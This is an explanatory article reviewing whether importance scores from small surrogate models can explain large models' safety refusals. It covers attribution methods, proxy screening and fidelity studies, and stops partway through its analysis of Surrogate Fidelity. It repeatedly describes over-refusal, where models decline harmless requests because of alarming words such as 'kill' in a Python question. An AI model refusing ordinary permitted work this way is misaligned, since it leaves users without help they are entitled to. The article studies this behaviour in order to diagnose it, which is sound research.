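# Do token importance estimates from small models predict what drives large models' safety decisions?

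## What the question means and how token importance is measured

Developers train large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to decline some requests and answer the rest. A model makes that choice based on the prompt, which it reads as tokens (words or pieces of words), so researchers who want to know why a model refused often ask which tokens mattered. They usually use token importance scores, also called attribution scores, which measure how much each piece of the prompt contributed to the model's output.

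The target model is the large or closed model whose decision needs explaining. Computing these scores on it often takes a lot of compute and is sometimes impossible, so researchers compute them on a smaller or more accessible model, called the surrogate model, and take the result as evidence about the target.

Much of the interest comes from over-refusal, in which a model declines a harmless request, often because it contains an alarming word. Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Over-Refusal*, collected several hundred such prompts ("How to strangle a tangled mess of Christmas lights?" is one), marked the words likely to cause refusals, and used importance scores to look for the words that did. A developer can use accurate scores to identify what to fix, but scores from a surrogate that reacts to different words won't show what triggers refusals in the target model.

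### Why researchers use a surrogate

Companies that sell access to a model through an API, the interface by which programs send prompts and receive replies, normally keep the model's weights and internal activations private. This rules out any scoring method that needs them. Some methods need only log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to the most likely next tokens, but many APIs don't return these either. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven models from four families but could not include Claude or GPT-5, because they give users no log-probabilities.

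The newest models are no more open. *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI's guide for developers, says to remove the log-probability fields from a request unless reasoning effort is set to "none", a setting that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not accept. GPT-6 Luna does accept it, but a score computed with reasoning off may not describe the same model with reasoning on. *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, Anthropic's page on calling Claude through OpenAI's software, lists log-probabilities as ignored in requests and always empty in responses. The interface also allows only one reply per request, and models from Claude 4.7 onward reject any temperature below 1 (temperature controls how random the sampling is).

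The other reason is compute. Scoring a prompt by deleting its parts one at a time takes a separate run for each part, and Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) note in *AttriBoT* that for long texts this can take orders of magnitude more compute than generating the reply. The compute per run grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so moving the work from a 70-billion-parameter model to an 8-billion-parameter one reduces it by a factor of nearly nine. Picov and Goru (2026) add in *RoPE-LIME* that scores are noisy when an API returns only text, because the researcher has to compare regenerated replies and a small edit to the prompt can produce a quite different reply.

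A surrogate is a smaller model from the same family, an unrelated open model, or a small classifier trained to copy the target's decisions.

The proxy that requires the fewest assumptions is a smaller model from the same family as the large one. Liu and colleagues used Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to explain the outputs of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, hoping that models with the same architecture, training data and training objective would depend on the same parts of a text. The researcher gives the small model the large model's reply and measures the probability the small model assigns to that reply with and without each passage.

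Many closed models have no open model from the same family, so an unrelated open model has to do the scoring. Picov and Goru query OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini once, keep its answer fixed, and pass the prompt and the answer to Qwen-8B, an open model from Alibaba, for all the scoring. This assumes that models from two companies assign the same answer a high probability for the same reasons. Their experiments don't test this assumption, because they compare the scores with words and sentences that human annotators had marked as important, which measures how well Qwen-8B agrees with people rather than with gpt-4o-mini.

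Trained classifiers have been used to study refusals the longest. Reuter and Schulze (2023), in *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, labelled 1,706 ChatGPT responses by hand, trained a classifier to recognise refusals, and used it to label the responses to 10,000 more questions. They then trained small models to predict from the question alone whether ChatGPT would refuse. The best reached 76% accuracy, only about 7 points above the roughly 69% that always predicting compliance would have scored. That baseline applies the compliance rates from their hand-labelled test (93% for sincere questions and 53% for insincere ones) to the mix they sampled, about four sincere questions for every six insincere ones.

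Reuter and Schulze also looked for reasons for refusal by listing the phrases with the largest weights in one of their simpler models. "Trump", plural names of demographic groups and "stupid" predicted refusal, while "what are" predicted an answer. These weights describe patterns across thousands of questions, so a controversial name may have a high weight because ChatGPT reacts to the name, or because people who type it tend to ask things that ChatGPT would refuse anyway. Reuter and Schulze acknowledge that they did not separate the two. More recent trained surrogates are larger but still far smaller than their targets. The one in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) has 181 million parameters, and its targets include GPT-4o mini.

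"Surrogate model" has another meaning in this literature. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) uses the term for a simple linear formula that a researcher fits to the target's own behaviour after deleting random parts of the prompt. The formula is a way of scoring words, and fitting it still requires access to the target.

### Turning a refusal into a number

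A refusal is a piece of text, and an importance score needs a quantity that can go up and down. The usual choice is the refusal log-odds, written ℓ(x) for a prompt x:

ℓ(x) = log [ P(refuse | x) / P(comply | x) ]

Zero means the model is equally likely to refuse and to comply. A value of +1.0 corresponds to a 73% chance of refusal and −2.0 to a 12% chance.

Researchers can't add up the probabilities of every possible refusal, so they approximate the total. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) describes a popular shortcut, which is to find the tokens that most often begin a given model's refusals and add up the probabilities the model assigns to them as the first token of its reply. The remaining probability counts as compliance. Refusals from Gemma 2B, a small Google model, usually begin with "I". This method gives a continuous score from a single run, without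 generating the reply.

The shortcut depends on refusals being formulaic, which held better for older models. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) counts 144 bare refusals by GPT-4o, 72% of them identical, and contrasts them with the more varied, reasoned refusals of newer models. Using lists of stock phrases to label whole replies has a similar problem. In *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026), a phrase list caught only 36% of the replies that human annotators had marked as refusals, while a dedicated safety model caught 84%. The shortcut is also harder to apply to models that reason before answering, because their first token is part of the reasoning and may reveal little about the decision.

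When log-probabilities are unavailable, researchers estimate the refusal rate by sampling several replies to the same prompt and having a judge, usually another language model, label each one. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) drew ten replies per prompt for most of their tests. One reply is often too few. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) tested four open models on 876 harmful prompts under twenty combinations of temperature and random seed. The label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single reply matched the verdict from many replies 92.5% of the time across all temperatures and 90.3% at temperature 1, the only value that recent Claude models accept.

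Even with ten replies per prompt, an estimated refusal rate is imprecise. If a model refuses half the time, the estimate has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, so a word that shifts refusal by ten points will usually be undetectable on any one prompt. Averaging over many prompts helps but requires many more replies. Scoring each word of a single twenty-word prompt already means collecting and labeling 210 replies, ten for the original and ten for each of the twenty shortened versions.

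The labels depend on what the judge counts as a refusal. Zhang and colleagues counted only explicit statements that the assistant cannot, will not or may not help, and their judges agreed almost perfectly (a Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, of at least 0.96). Larsen added a category for partial answers, and kappa between two judges was 0.62. Reuter and Schulze began with two categories, ended with eight, and concluded that refusal lies on a continuum. If researchers measure refusal differently in the surrogate and the target, the comparison can therefore go wrong before they score any words.

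### Four ways to score a word

**Leave-one-out scores** are the most direct. Remove word i, run the model again, and subtract:

aᵢ = ℓ(x) − ℓ(x without word i)

A positive score means the word made refusal more likely, and a negative score means it made refusal less likely. Scoring a prompt of n words takes n + 1 runs and requires only the model's outputs. Liu and colleagues apply the same subtraction to the log-probability of the whole reply instead, which suits explanations of answers as well as refusals.

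Deletion misses the importance of redundant tokens. Suppose a prompt contains two alarming words, and either one alone would raise the log-odds by 2. Removing one doesn't change the log-odds because the other is still there, so both words score zero.

**Shapley values**, which come from cooperative game theory, deal with this by testing each word in every possible company:

φᵢ = Σ w(S) · [ ℓ(S with word i) − ℓ(S) ], where w(S) = |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!

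The sum runs over every set S of the other words, and |S| is the number of words in S. The weights w(S) make the result an average over all the orders in which the words could be added to an empty prompt. In the example with two alarming words, each gets a score of 1. The method needs no more access than deletion does, but an exact calculation takes 2ⁿ runs for n words, which is more than a million for twenty words. In practice, researchers sample some of the combinations and estimate the rest.

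**Integrated gradients** replace deletion with calculus. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, and the researcher slides those numbers in small steps from a neutral baseline x′ (all zeros, say) to their real values x. At each step the researcher computes the gradient, the rate at which the log-odds change as each number changes:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ [ ∂ℓ(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα

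A word's score is the sum of the results over all the numbers that belong to that word, and the scores of all the words add up to ℓ(x) − ℓ(x′). Each step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, and the backward pass requires the model's weights. There are commonly some tens of steps or more, but the number does not have to grow with the number of words.

**Attention weights** come almost free. Inside a transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, components called attention heads assign weights to the earlier tokens, and these weights govern how much information each token passes forward. A common score averages them over all L layers and all H heads in each layer:

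attnᵢ = (1 / LH) · Σ (weight on word i from the position where the reply begins)

A researcher who can see inside the model can get all the attention weights from one ordinary run. Chlenski and colleagues also took the maximum over heads and layers, and tried "rollout", which multiplies the weights through successive layers to trace how information flows. Cohen-Wang and colleagues learn a separate coefficient for each head, so that the weighted sum predicts the effect of deletion. A plain attention weight is never negative, so it cannot show whether a word provokes a refusal or prevents one.

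| Method | Access needed | Runs for a prompt of n words |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Outputs only | n + 1 |
| Shapley values | Outputs only | 2ⁿ exactly, fewer with sampling |
| Integrated gradients | Weights, for gradients | One forward and one backward pass per step |
| Attention weights | Internal activations | 1 |

An outsider can therefore run only leave-one-out and Shapley scoring on a closed model, and these are the methods that need more queries as the prompt gets longer. Even without a surrogate, any of these scores may also be unfaithful, meaning that they don't match what actually changes the output of the model they came from.

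### A worked example with invented numbers

The example here is the harmless programming question "How do I kill a Python process". The three models and the figures below are invented. Each drop is a word's leave-one-out score, which is the amount by which the refusal log-odds fall when that word is removed.

| | Small model | Large model | Mid-sized model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds, full prompt | +1.0 | −2.0 | +1.0 |
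| Chance of refusal | 73% | 12% | 73% |
| Drop without "kill" | 2.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Drop without "Python" | −1.0 | −2.5 | 0.1 |
| Drop without "process" | −0.3 | −1.5 | 2.0 |

The small model refuses, but without "kill" its log-odds fall to −1.5 and it would probably answer. The large model answers. Deleting "kill" barely changes its log-odds, but deleting "Python" raises them to +0.5, enough to make it refuse. The most important word for the large model is therefore "Python", which marks the question as being about computers.

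Now compare the two sets of drops by squared correlation, the measure that Chlenski and colleagues use for questions with two possible answers. For scores aᵢ from one model and bᵢ from another, with averages ā and b̄, it is

r² = [ Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) ]² / [ Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(bᵢ − b̄)² ]

R² runs from 0 to 1 and measures the share of variation in one set of scores that a straight-line formula can predict from the other. For the small and large models, it is about 0.98. By this measure the small model is an excellent stand-in for the large one, even though the two models make opposite decisions and the word with the largest effect differs between them.

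Squared correlation ignores any constant shift between two sets of scores, and here the large model's drops are close to 0.8 times the small model's, minus 1.5. That shift accounts for most of the difference between a model in which "kill" counts as evidence of danger and one in which "Python" counts as evidence of safety. Real studies use far more than three data points (Chlenski and colleagues pooled 27,516 pieces of text from 3,270 prompts in one test), but squared correlation ignores constant shifts at any sample size.

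The mid-sized model has the reverse problem. Its log-odds on this prompt equal the small model's exactly, so the decisions match, but its refusal depends on "process". The correlation between its drops and the small model's is slightly negative. Squaring the correlation gives about 0.08 and hides the sign, so two models with exactly opposite scores would get a perfect 1.

So "the surrogate agrees with the target" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for another.

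Agreement between a small model (the surrogate) and a large one (the target) can mean that they make the same decisions. Researchers measure this as prediction fidelity, which is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the target's over a set of prompts. Chlenski and colleagues compute it as the squared correlation between the two models' log-odds. Attribution fidelity is the same comparison applied to importance scores, and in their tests it was usually lower than prediction fidelity.

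It can mean that the models put the words in the same order. Spearman's rank correlation checks this by replacing each score with its rank. When there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σdᵢ² / [ n(n² − 1) ]

where dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of word i. A value of 1 means identical order and −1 means reversed order. In the example the small and large models score a perfect 1, since both put "kill" highest, then "process", then "Python". But that ranking respects the sign of the scores. Rank the words by the size of their effect in either direction and ρ falls to −0.5.

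Prediction can also mean that the two models share their single most important word. Top-word agreement is the percentage of prompts on which they do, and it again depends on whether importance takes the sign of a word's effect into account. For example, the word that pushes hardest towards refusal is "kill" in both models, but the word with the largest effect in either direction is "kill" in one and "Python" in the other. The largest effect in either direction is the useful measure for explaining why the large model answered.

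Top-word agreement also needs a baseline, because chance matches are common in short prompts. Chlenski and colleagues compared the open model Qwen 2.5-14B with GPT-4o on true-or-false questions about a passage. On the third of prompts where one sentence strongly supported Qwen's own answer, Qwen picked out GPT-4o's most influential sentence 82% of the time, compared with 29% for chance and 63% for a simple word-overlap rule. On the other prompts, Qwen's rate was 47%.

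The strongest interpretation of the question is that the same internal cause drives both models' decisions, which an importance score alone cannot establish. Chlenski and colleagues note that a deletion score measures the effect of changing the input and does not fully describe the internal mechanism. Two models could show identical drops when "kill", "Python" and "process" are deleted, even if one relies on a general representation of violence and the other on a memorised link between the word "kill" and refusing. Replacing "kill" with "terminate" or "murder" might reveal the difference. Examining the activations might too, but that requires access to both models' weights.

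## The case that a small model can stand in for a large one

Most language models have similar architectures and much the same training text, and they behave alike on many inputs. If two models also respond alike to slightly edited versions of one prompt, their leave-one-out importance scores must be close, because each score is the difference between two responses.

Suppose that, for a prompt and for every version of it with one word removed, the small model's refusal log-odds equal the large model's plus a constant, give or take an error of at most ε. The constant cancels in the subtraction, so for every word i

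|aᵢ(small) − aᵢ(large)| ≤ 2ε

A small model that is uniformly more cautious than the large one can therefore still give the right scores. The guarantee is useful only when ε is small compared with the effects of the words. If removing a word usually moves the log-odds by 0.4 and ε is 0.5, the bound allows almost any ranking. Chlenski and colleagues found that models' scores usually agree less than their outputs do, which suggests that ε may often be too large.

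Research on training data gives the argument some support. This research tries to identify which documents shaped a model's behaviour, but measuring that directly in a large model would mean retraining it many times. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) reports that training data influences small and large models in consistent ways, and its experiments include using a small model's scores to choose a large model's training text. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) found that proxy models with an architecture like the target's worked even when the sizes differed, but that those with a different architecture could do much worse.

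Engineers also use small models to select which parts of a prompt a large model will read. In *Speculative Prefill* (2025), a small model picks the important tokens and the large model processes only those. *Cross-Family Speculative Prefill* (2026) does this with a small model from a different family. It takes each token's highest attention weight over all layers and heads, averages that over several generated tokens, smooths the result and keeps the best-scoring chunks. *Draft-based Approximate Inference for LLMs* (2025) describes a small model's attention scores as reliable estimates of which tokens matter to the large model.

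Compression is easier than explanation, though, because a compressor that keeps the important words can also keep many unimportant ones. Explaining why a model declined a twelve-word question requires judging the importance of individual words correctly.

### AttriBoT: a small model scores the large model's reply

The most direct evidence about prompts comes from AttriBoT, which Liu and colleagues released in November 2024. It takes a question and a long context, such as an encyclopedia article, which the researcher divides into "sources" (sentences or paragraphs).

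1. The target reads the question and the context and writes a response R.
2. A small model from the same family reads all three and computes the log-probability of R.
3. The researcher removes one source, and the small model computes the log-probability of R again.
4. The drop is that source's score. After repeating step 3 for every source, the researcher uses the small model's scores in place of the target's.

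scoreᵢ = log p_small(R | Q, C) − log p_small(R | Q, C without sᵢ)

The small model's estimate of R's probability only has to fall when the target's would, so the small model doesn't have to produce R itself. This could be an advantage for refusals, since a small model that would have answered a request might still help explain why a large one declined it.

Besides the Llama models, Liu and colleagues tested Qwen 2.5 72B as a target, with five smaller Qwen models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters as stand-ins. All the tasks were open-book question answering. They used about a thousand examples from each of three datasets, SQuAD 2.0 (questions about a Wikipedia article), HotpotQA (questions that combine facts from several articles, with irrelevant paragraphs mixed in) and QASPER (questions about research papers).

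On HotpotQA, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's sentence scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.94 with the 70-billion-parameter model's. The 1-billion-parameter model's scores had a correlation of 0.88, which is strong for a model with one seventieth of the parameters. For comparison with the r² used earlier, the squared correlations are about 0.88 and 0.77.

Some of the agreement probably comes from the task. A HotpotQA prompt in these tests had about 41 sentences, and usually only a few of them bear on the question. The rest should score near zero in any competent model, so a handful of large scores would produce most of the correlation. Any good reader would also choose the sentences with large scores. Liu and colleagues found that their approximations held up better against the sentences human annotators had marked than against the target model's own scores.

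They also tried stand-ins from a different model family, such as Mistral 7B for Llama 70B, and report that this can degrade the results "somewhat". If shared training were the main reason for the agreement, changing families should have degraded the results more. Much of the agreement therefore seems to come from the text itself.

The speed-up of more than 300 times comes from a combination of methods. Replacing a 70-billion-parameter model with a 1-billion-parameter one cuts compute by a factor of about 70. Reusing stored computations for the unchanged beginning of the prompt made scoring about 1.6 times faster in practice. The other large reduction comes from removing whole paragraphs first, then scoring sentences only within the paragraphs that mattered. With these methods combined, scoring a response took about a thirtieth of the time needed to generate it.

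AttriBoT can also use the small model only to shortlist sentences, which the target model then scores. The 8-billion-parameter model's ten-sentence shortlist contained 85% of the sentences that stood out in the 70-billion-parameter model's own scores. This is safer than using the small model's scores directly because the final scores come from the target, but in this form it requires the target's log-probabilities.

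### Testing a proxy before relying on it

*Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), from a separate group at Peking University, addresses closed models that have no open model in the same family. It proposes using whatever cheap model is available, after testing it.

They started from two standard explanation methods, LIME and Kernel SHAP. LIME makes many versions of a prompt with random parts missing (1,000 in these experiments), records the model's answer to each, and fits a simple formula to the answers:

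g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ

Here zᵢ is 1 if part i is present and 0 if it is missing, and the weight wᵢ is that part's importance score. LIME gives more influence to versions close to the original prompt. Kernel SHAP fits the same kind of formula but weights the versions so that each wᵢ estimates a Shapley value. With either method, a researcher using a proxy collects the 1,000 answers from the small model instead of the large one.

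Small models are much cheaper to run. Explaining 50 prompts with GPT-4o takes 50,000 queries, which cost more than $100 by the paper's estimate. GPT-4o input then cost $2.50 per million tokens, compared with $0.07 for Qwen 2.5 7B. A researcher could run the smallest Qwen models on one consumer graphics card.

A cheap model may not behave like the target on a given task, so Liu, Yu and colleagues check it in two stages. The first happens once per task. The researcher draws prompts on which the two models give the same answer, computes both explanations for each prompt, and records

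dᵢ = q_proxy(xᵢ) − 0.9 · q_target(xᵢ)

where q is the fidelity of an explanation, a measure of how well its formula predicts the target. After each prompt the researcher computes a 99% confidence interval for the average of d. If the whole interval lies above zero, the proxy passes. If it lies below zero, or if 50 prompts don't settle the matter, the proxy fails.

In the second stage, both models answer each new prompt once, and the researcher uses the proxy's explanation only if the answers match.

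The first stage needs real explanations from the target. In the worst case, that takes the same 50,000 queries the method is supposed to avoid, so the method saves queries only for someone with many more prompts of the same kind. Checking the interval after every prompt also gives a poor proxy repeated chances to pass by luck, so the true error rate is higher than the confidence level implies. A stricter interval can fix this.

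The second stage is harder to defend for refusals. It would discard the earlier Python example because the small model refuses it and the large one answers, yet a developer would especially want to know why the two models differ on prompts like this. It would also accept the mid-sized model as a proxy for the small one because both refuse, even though different words drive their refusals.

There is also some evidence that how closely a proxy matches a model's behaviour is a poor guide to the proxy's usefulness. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) studies AI agents, models that act by calling software tools. It compares how often a proxy reproduced the agent's action with how well the proxy's scores picked out the sources behind that action, as marked by outside annotators. Proxies that reproduced the action more often did not consistently pick out the sources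 better. Two Granite models reproduced the recorded actions much less often than Qwen3.5-9B did when it served as its own proxy, yet they ranked the marked sources higher. This helps the case for small models, but a proxy can agree with annotators about what should have mattered and still miss what the agent relied on.

### What "over 90% fidelity" and "88.2% cheaper" mean

The experiments covered twelve models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek V3, two Llama 3.1 models and seven Qwen 2.5 models. The cost results cover seven of these as targets, from Qwen 2.5 14B up to GPT-4o, with cheaper models as proxies. The main tasks were classifying 2,210 film-review sentences as positive or negative (the SST dataset), answering 1,321 multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU), and giving short answers to 200 questions that people had typed into Google (Natural Questions).

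Liu, Yu and colleagues report that proxy explanations kept over 90% of the fidelity of the target's own. They define fidelity as the accuracy with which the fitted formula g predicts the target's answers on the shortened prompts:

fidelity(x) = share of shortened prompts z for which g(z) matches the target's answer

The 90% is closer to a measure of prediction fidelity than of attribution fidelity. It does not compare the weights that the proxy and the target give to each word, so it does not mean that they gave 90% of the words the same importance. But it applies to variations on a single prompt, where a good prediction usually needs roughly sensible weights.

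An explanation can pass this test without identifying which words matter. Suppose GPT-4o still calls a review positive in 85% of the review's shortened versions. A formula that gives every word a weight of zero and always predicts "positive" then has a fidelity of 0.85. If the formula fitted to GPT-4o's own answers has a fidelity of 0.93, the zero-weight formula reaches 91% of that, which is enough to pass. Real proxy explanations are surely better than this, but passing the test is weak evidence that their weights for individual words are right.

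The 90% figure is also the screening threshold, and any proxy that clearly fell short of it would have failed. How often cheap models passed is therefore more informative. At least one passed for every combination of the seven targets, three tasks and two explanation methods, which is a good record for this kind of task.

The cost figure depends a lot on the setup. These are the savings for explaining GPT-4o with LIME, converted from the paper's cost ratios:

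| Proxy | Film reviews | Exam questions | Short answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average approved proxy, at API prices | 88.6% | 70.7% | 82.5% |
| Best approved proxy, at API prices | 90.3% | 79.3% | 86.5% |
| Best approved proxy, run locally | 92.9% | 82.2% | 90.5% |

Savings with the best locally run proxy average 88.2% over all 42 combinations of target, task and method, which matches the paper's headline number. For someone who doesn't know in advance which proxy is best, a typical approved proxy at API prices saves about 67% on average, which is still a lot. Savings were smallest on exam questions, probably because small models get more of them wrong, so they disagree with the target and fail the second check.

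The practical uses are better evidence than the fidelity figure. Liu, Yu and colleagues used proxy explanations to find the least useful worked examples in a long GPT-4o prompt, and removed them without hurting GPT-4o's performance. This tests the proxy's scores on the target itself, because unchanged performance shows that the removed examples mattered little, as the scores predicted. Without querying the target, they also used proxies to find poisoned examples, which someone has planted in a prompt to corrupt the answers. Both uses deal with whole examples, which are much larger units than the words of a request.

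### Training a surrogate to copy the target

A researcher can also build a surrogate from the target's own replies. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* trains a sentence scorer called ESCI on 20,000 prompts and responses, using only their text.

Training has two steps. A first network learns to assign a low number, called the energy, to pairs of prompt and response that came from the target, and a higher number to altered pairs. Some altered pairs combine the prompt with an answer from a human or an older model, and others combine part of a prompt with part of the response to a different prompt. A second network then learns to select prompt sentences for a given sentence of the response. Its training favors selections that have low energy when paired with that sentence and leave a remainder with high energy, and it penalizes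 selecting too much.

Once trained, ESCI scores a prompt without querying the target. The researchers' version of LIME needed 1,000 queries for each prompt, so scoring 20 prompts with it takes as many queries as collecting ESCI's 20,000 training responses. Training took about 30 hours on two modest graphics cards, both Nvidia T4s.

The results on accuracy are mixed. To test faithfulness, the researchers gave the target only the selected sentences, then only the others, and measured how much better the new text preserved the original response sentence in the first case. The task was writing short biographies from lists of facts. On their preferred measure, whether the new text logically implies the original sentence, ESCI scored 0.11 for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.13 for LIME and 0.06 for a program that matches words between the prompt and the response. On the other two measures, word matching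 did far better than ESCI, scoring 0.73 against 0.12 on one of them. Word matching has an advantage when the task is to restate facts, but a surrogate trained on 20,000 responses should beat it more convincingly.

These faithfulness tests used open models. For GPT-4o mini, the only closed target, the researchers checked whether ESCI's selections matched the sentences other language models picked when asked to judge. This shows that the selections are plausible, but not whether GPT-4o mini relied on those sentences.

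Refusals would be difficult for this design. The first network's training puts nine tenths of its weight on matching pieces of prompts with pieces of their own responses. If the target declines a hundred different requests with the same stock sentence, the network cannot learn which refusal belongs to which request. Classifiers such as Reuter and Schulze's avoid this problem by predicting the decision directly, though theirs was not very accurate.

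### None of these tests used refusals

The tests of AttriBoT, the screened proxies and ESCI used reading questions, film reviews, exam questions, everyday questions and biographies. None measured which words made a model refuse a request. Liu and colleagues expected results on question answering to carry over to other settings and thought AttriBoT would help detect malicious prompts, but tested neither. The ESCI paper lists safety auditing as future work.

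This gap matters because the agreement seems to come from the text itself. When the text answers a question, the sentence containing the answer should matter to every model that reads well. But whether "kill" should matter in a question about Python depends on what a developer taught the model during safety training, and two models that read the question equally well can have learned to treat the word differently.

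The case for using a small model as a surrogate is therefore strongest when both models belong to the same family and were released together, because the developer probably trained them on much the same safety data. The case is weakest when researchers use one company's open model to explain another company's closed model, even though closed models are where they most need a surrogate.

Supporters could settle much of this with methods they already have. For an open family such as Llama or Qwen, they can compute leave-one-out scores on refusals in both the small and the large model and compare them word by word. They should compare the scores directly rather than rely on fidelity as Liu, Yu and colleagues define it. A model that refuses a harmful request will often refuse most shortened versions of it too, so a formula that always predicts refusal would pass the fidelity test.

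Testing a closed target is harder but still affordable. Fifty prompts of twenty words each, with ten replies for every version, come to 10,500 replies. These would cost about $21 at the rate used in the $100 estimate for GPT-4o, though replies to open-ended requests are longer and would cost more. Averages over the fifty prompts could then show whether the surrogate's top-scoring words also affect the target's replies.

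## The case that models agree on answers but not on reasons

Using a surrogate assumes that when two models make the same decision, they do so for the same reasons. This assumption often fails in simpler kinds of machine learning. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained models on 24 datasets from fields such as credit scoring and compared only those whose predictions matched. In 35.4% of these comparisons, the two models ranked the input features so differently that the Spearman correlation between their Shapley values was below 0.5. For example, one model might rate a defendant high-risk mainly because of prior convictions, and another mainly because of age.

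Most of that disagreement was between different kinds of model, such as decision trees and linear formulas. Models of the same kind agreed closely, which gives some support for using surrogates, since nearly all language models are transformers. But *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) reports that models trained from different random initial weights often had markedly different attributions, even when they were about equally accurate and put an input in the same class.

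The fullest test on language models is *Surrogate Fidelity*, by Chlenski and colleagues at Meta. Its main claim is that models that give the same answer often do so for different reasons. Checks added in a later revision show which part of this claim holds up.

### What a leave-one-out score measures inside a model

After its last layer, a transformer has a list of numbers, z, for the position where its reply will begin. Every token t in the vocabulary has a list of the same length, uₜ. The dot product z · uₜ (multiply the lists entry by entry and add up the results) is the token's raw score, and the model turns raw scores into probabilities:

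P(t) = exp(z · uₜ) / Σₛ exp(z · uₛ)

log P(t) = z · uₜ − C

Here C is the logarithm of the sum in the first line, which runs over the whole vocabulary. An API that returns only a few log-probabilities doesn't reveal C. But C is the same for every token, so it cancels when a researcher subtracts one log-probability from another. For a question with the answers "true" and "false", the log-odds are

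ℓ(x) = log P(true) − log P(false) = z · (u_true − u_false) = z · v

The list v, called the readout direction, is fixed for a given model and pair of answers, so the log-odds are a linear function of the model's last internal state. Anyone with the two answers' log-probabilities can compute the log-odds.

Now delete a sentence, so that z becomes z′, and write Δz for the difference z − z′. The leave-one-out score is

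Δℓ = z · v − z′ · v = Δz · v = |Δz| · |v| · cos θ

where θ is the angle between Δz and v. Since |v| doesn't change, the score depends on how much the deletion changes the internal state, |Δz|, and on how well that change lines up with the readout direction, cos θ.

Suppose that in two invented models |v| is 2 and deleting a certain sentence gives a |Δz| of 10. If cos θ is 0.3 in one model and −0.3 in the other, the scores are +6 and −6. The deletion disturbs both models equally, but the sentence counts as evidence for "true" in one and for "false" in the other. If cos θ is 0, the deletion has no effect on the answer. In the open models that Chlenski and colleagues examined, cos θ was usually near zero and reached about 0.4 at most, so most of what a deletion changes inside a model has little to do with the answer.

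Models write "true" in several ways ("True", "TRUE" and so on), and adding up the variants makes the linear formula an approximation, though here a very close one. The state z is also the output of a final rescaling step, which a deletion can affect. The effect through rescaling was between 6% and 16% as large as the direct effect.

The derivation is also the reason for using squared correlation. If one model's internal states were a fixed linear transformation of another's, and the transformation also matched their readout directions, the two models' leave-one-out scores would be linearly related and r² would be 1. A low r² rules out that kind of match, but not looser kinds of similarity.

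### Eleven models on four benchmarks

Chlenski and colleagues compared four Qwen 2.5 models (0.5 to 14 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They ran the Qwen models and the smallest Llama themselves, so they could see those five models' internals. They used the other six through APIs that returned the 19 most likely candidates for the first token of each reply.

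Most of the analysis uses BoolQ, a set of 3,270 true-or-false questions, each with a passage from Wikipedia. The researchers used a system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a user's message) to tell the model to answer only "true" or "false". They deleted every sentence one at a time, including those in the system prompt and the question. Doing the same for every word would have taken 476,154 deletions, so they sampled 10,000.

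These are the median squared correlations on BoolQ:

| What they compared | Deleting sentences | Deleting words |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds (prediction fidelity) | 0.718 | 0.719 |
| Leave-one-out scores (attribution fidelity) | 0.451 | 0.168 |
| Size of the internal change | 0.843 | 0.538 |
| Alignment with the readout direction | 0.201 | 0.019 |
| Average attention | 0.904 | 0.801 |
| One model's attention with another model's leave-one-out scores | 0.002 | 0.002 |

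The top two rows cover all 55 pairs of models. The next three cover the ten pairs among the five open models, and the last uses the open models' attention to predict every model's scores.

The drop in agreement from 0.451 to 0.168 matters most for refusals, because people who study refusals usually want to know about words. Measurement noise doesn't explain the drop, since the five open models give exactly the same output every time and agreement among them also fell, from 0.399 to 0.165.

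Prediction fidelity was also higher than attribution fidelity on the other benchmarks, which are ANLI (judging whether a statement follows from a text), WinoGrande (choosing which of two nouns fills a blank) and RACE (a multiple-choice reading exam). Across all the tests, prediction fidelity was higher in 360 of 385 comparisons. WinoGrande had the lowest agreement of both kinds, at 0.224 for predictions and 0.152 for leave-one-out scores.

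These figures appear to conflict with AttriBoT's. In AttriBoT, the sentence scores of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B had a squared correlation of about 0.88, while the three pairs here of Llama 3.1 8B and a larger Llama had a median of 0.450. The tasks probably account for much of the difference. Irrelevant sentences push the correlation up, and BoolQ has fewer of them because its passages are much shorter than HotpotQA's. AttriBoT also measures whether a sentence makes a whole written reply more likely, while a BoolQ score measures whether it favors "true" over "false". Two models can easily differ on which answer a sentence favors, even when it is relevant for both. A refusal score is more like a BoolQ score.

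### How much of the gap is real

A squared correlation of 0.451 is hard to interpret without knowing what chance would produce and how high the number could go.

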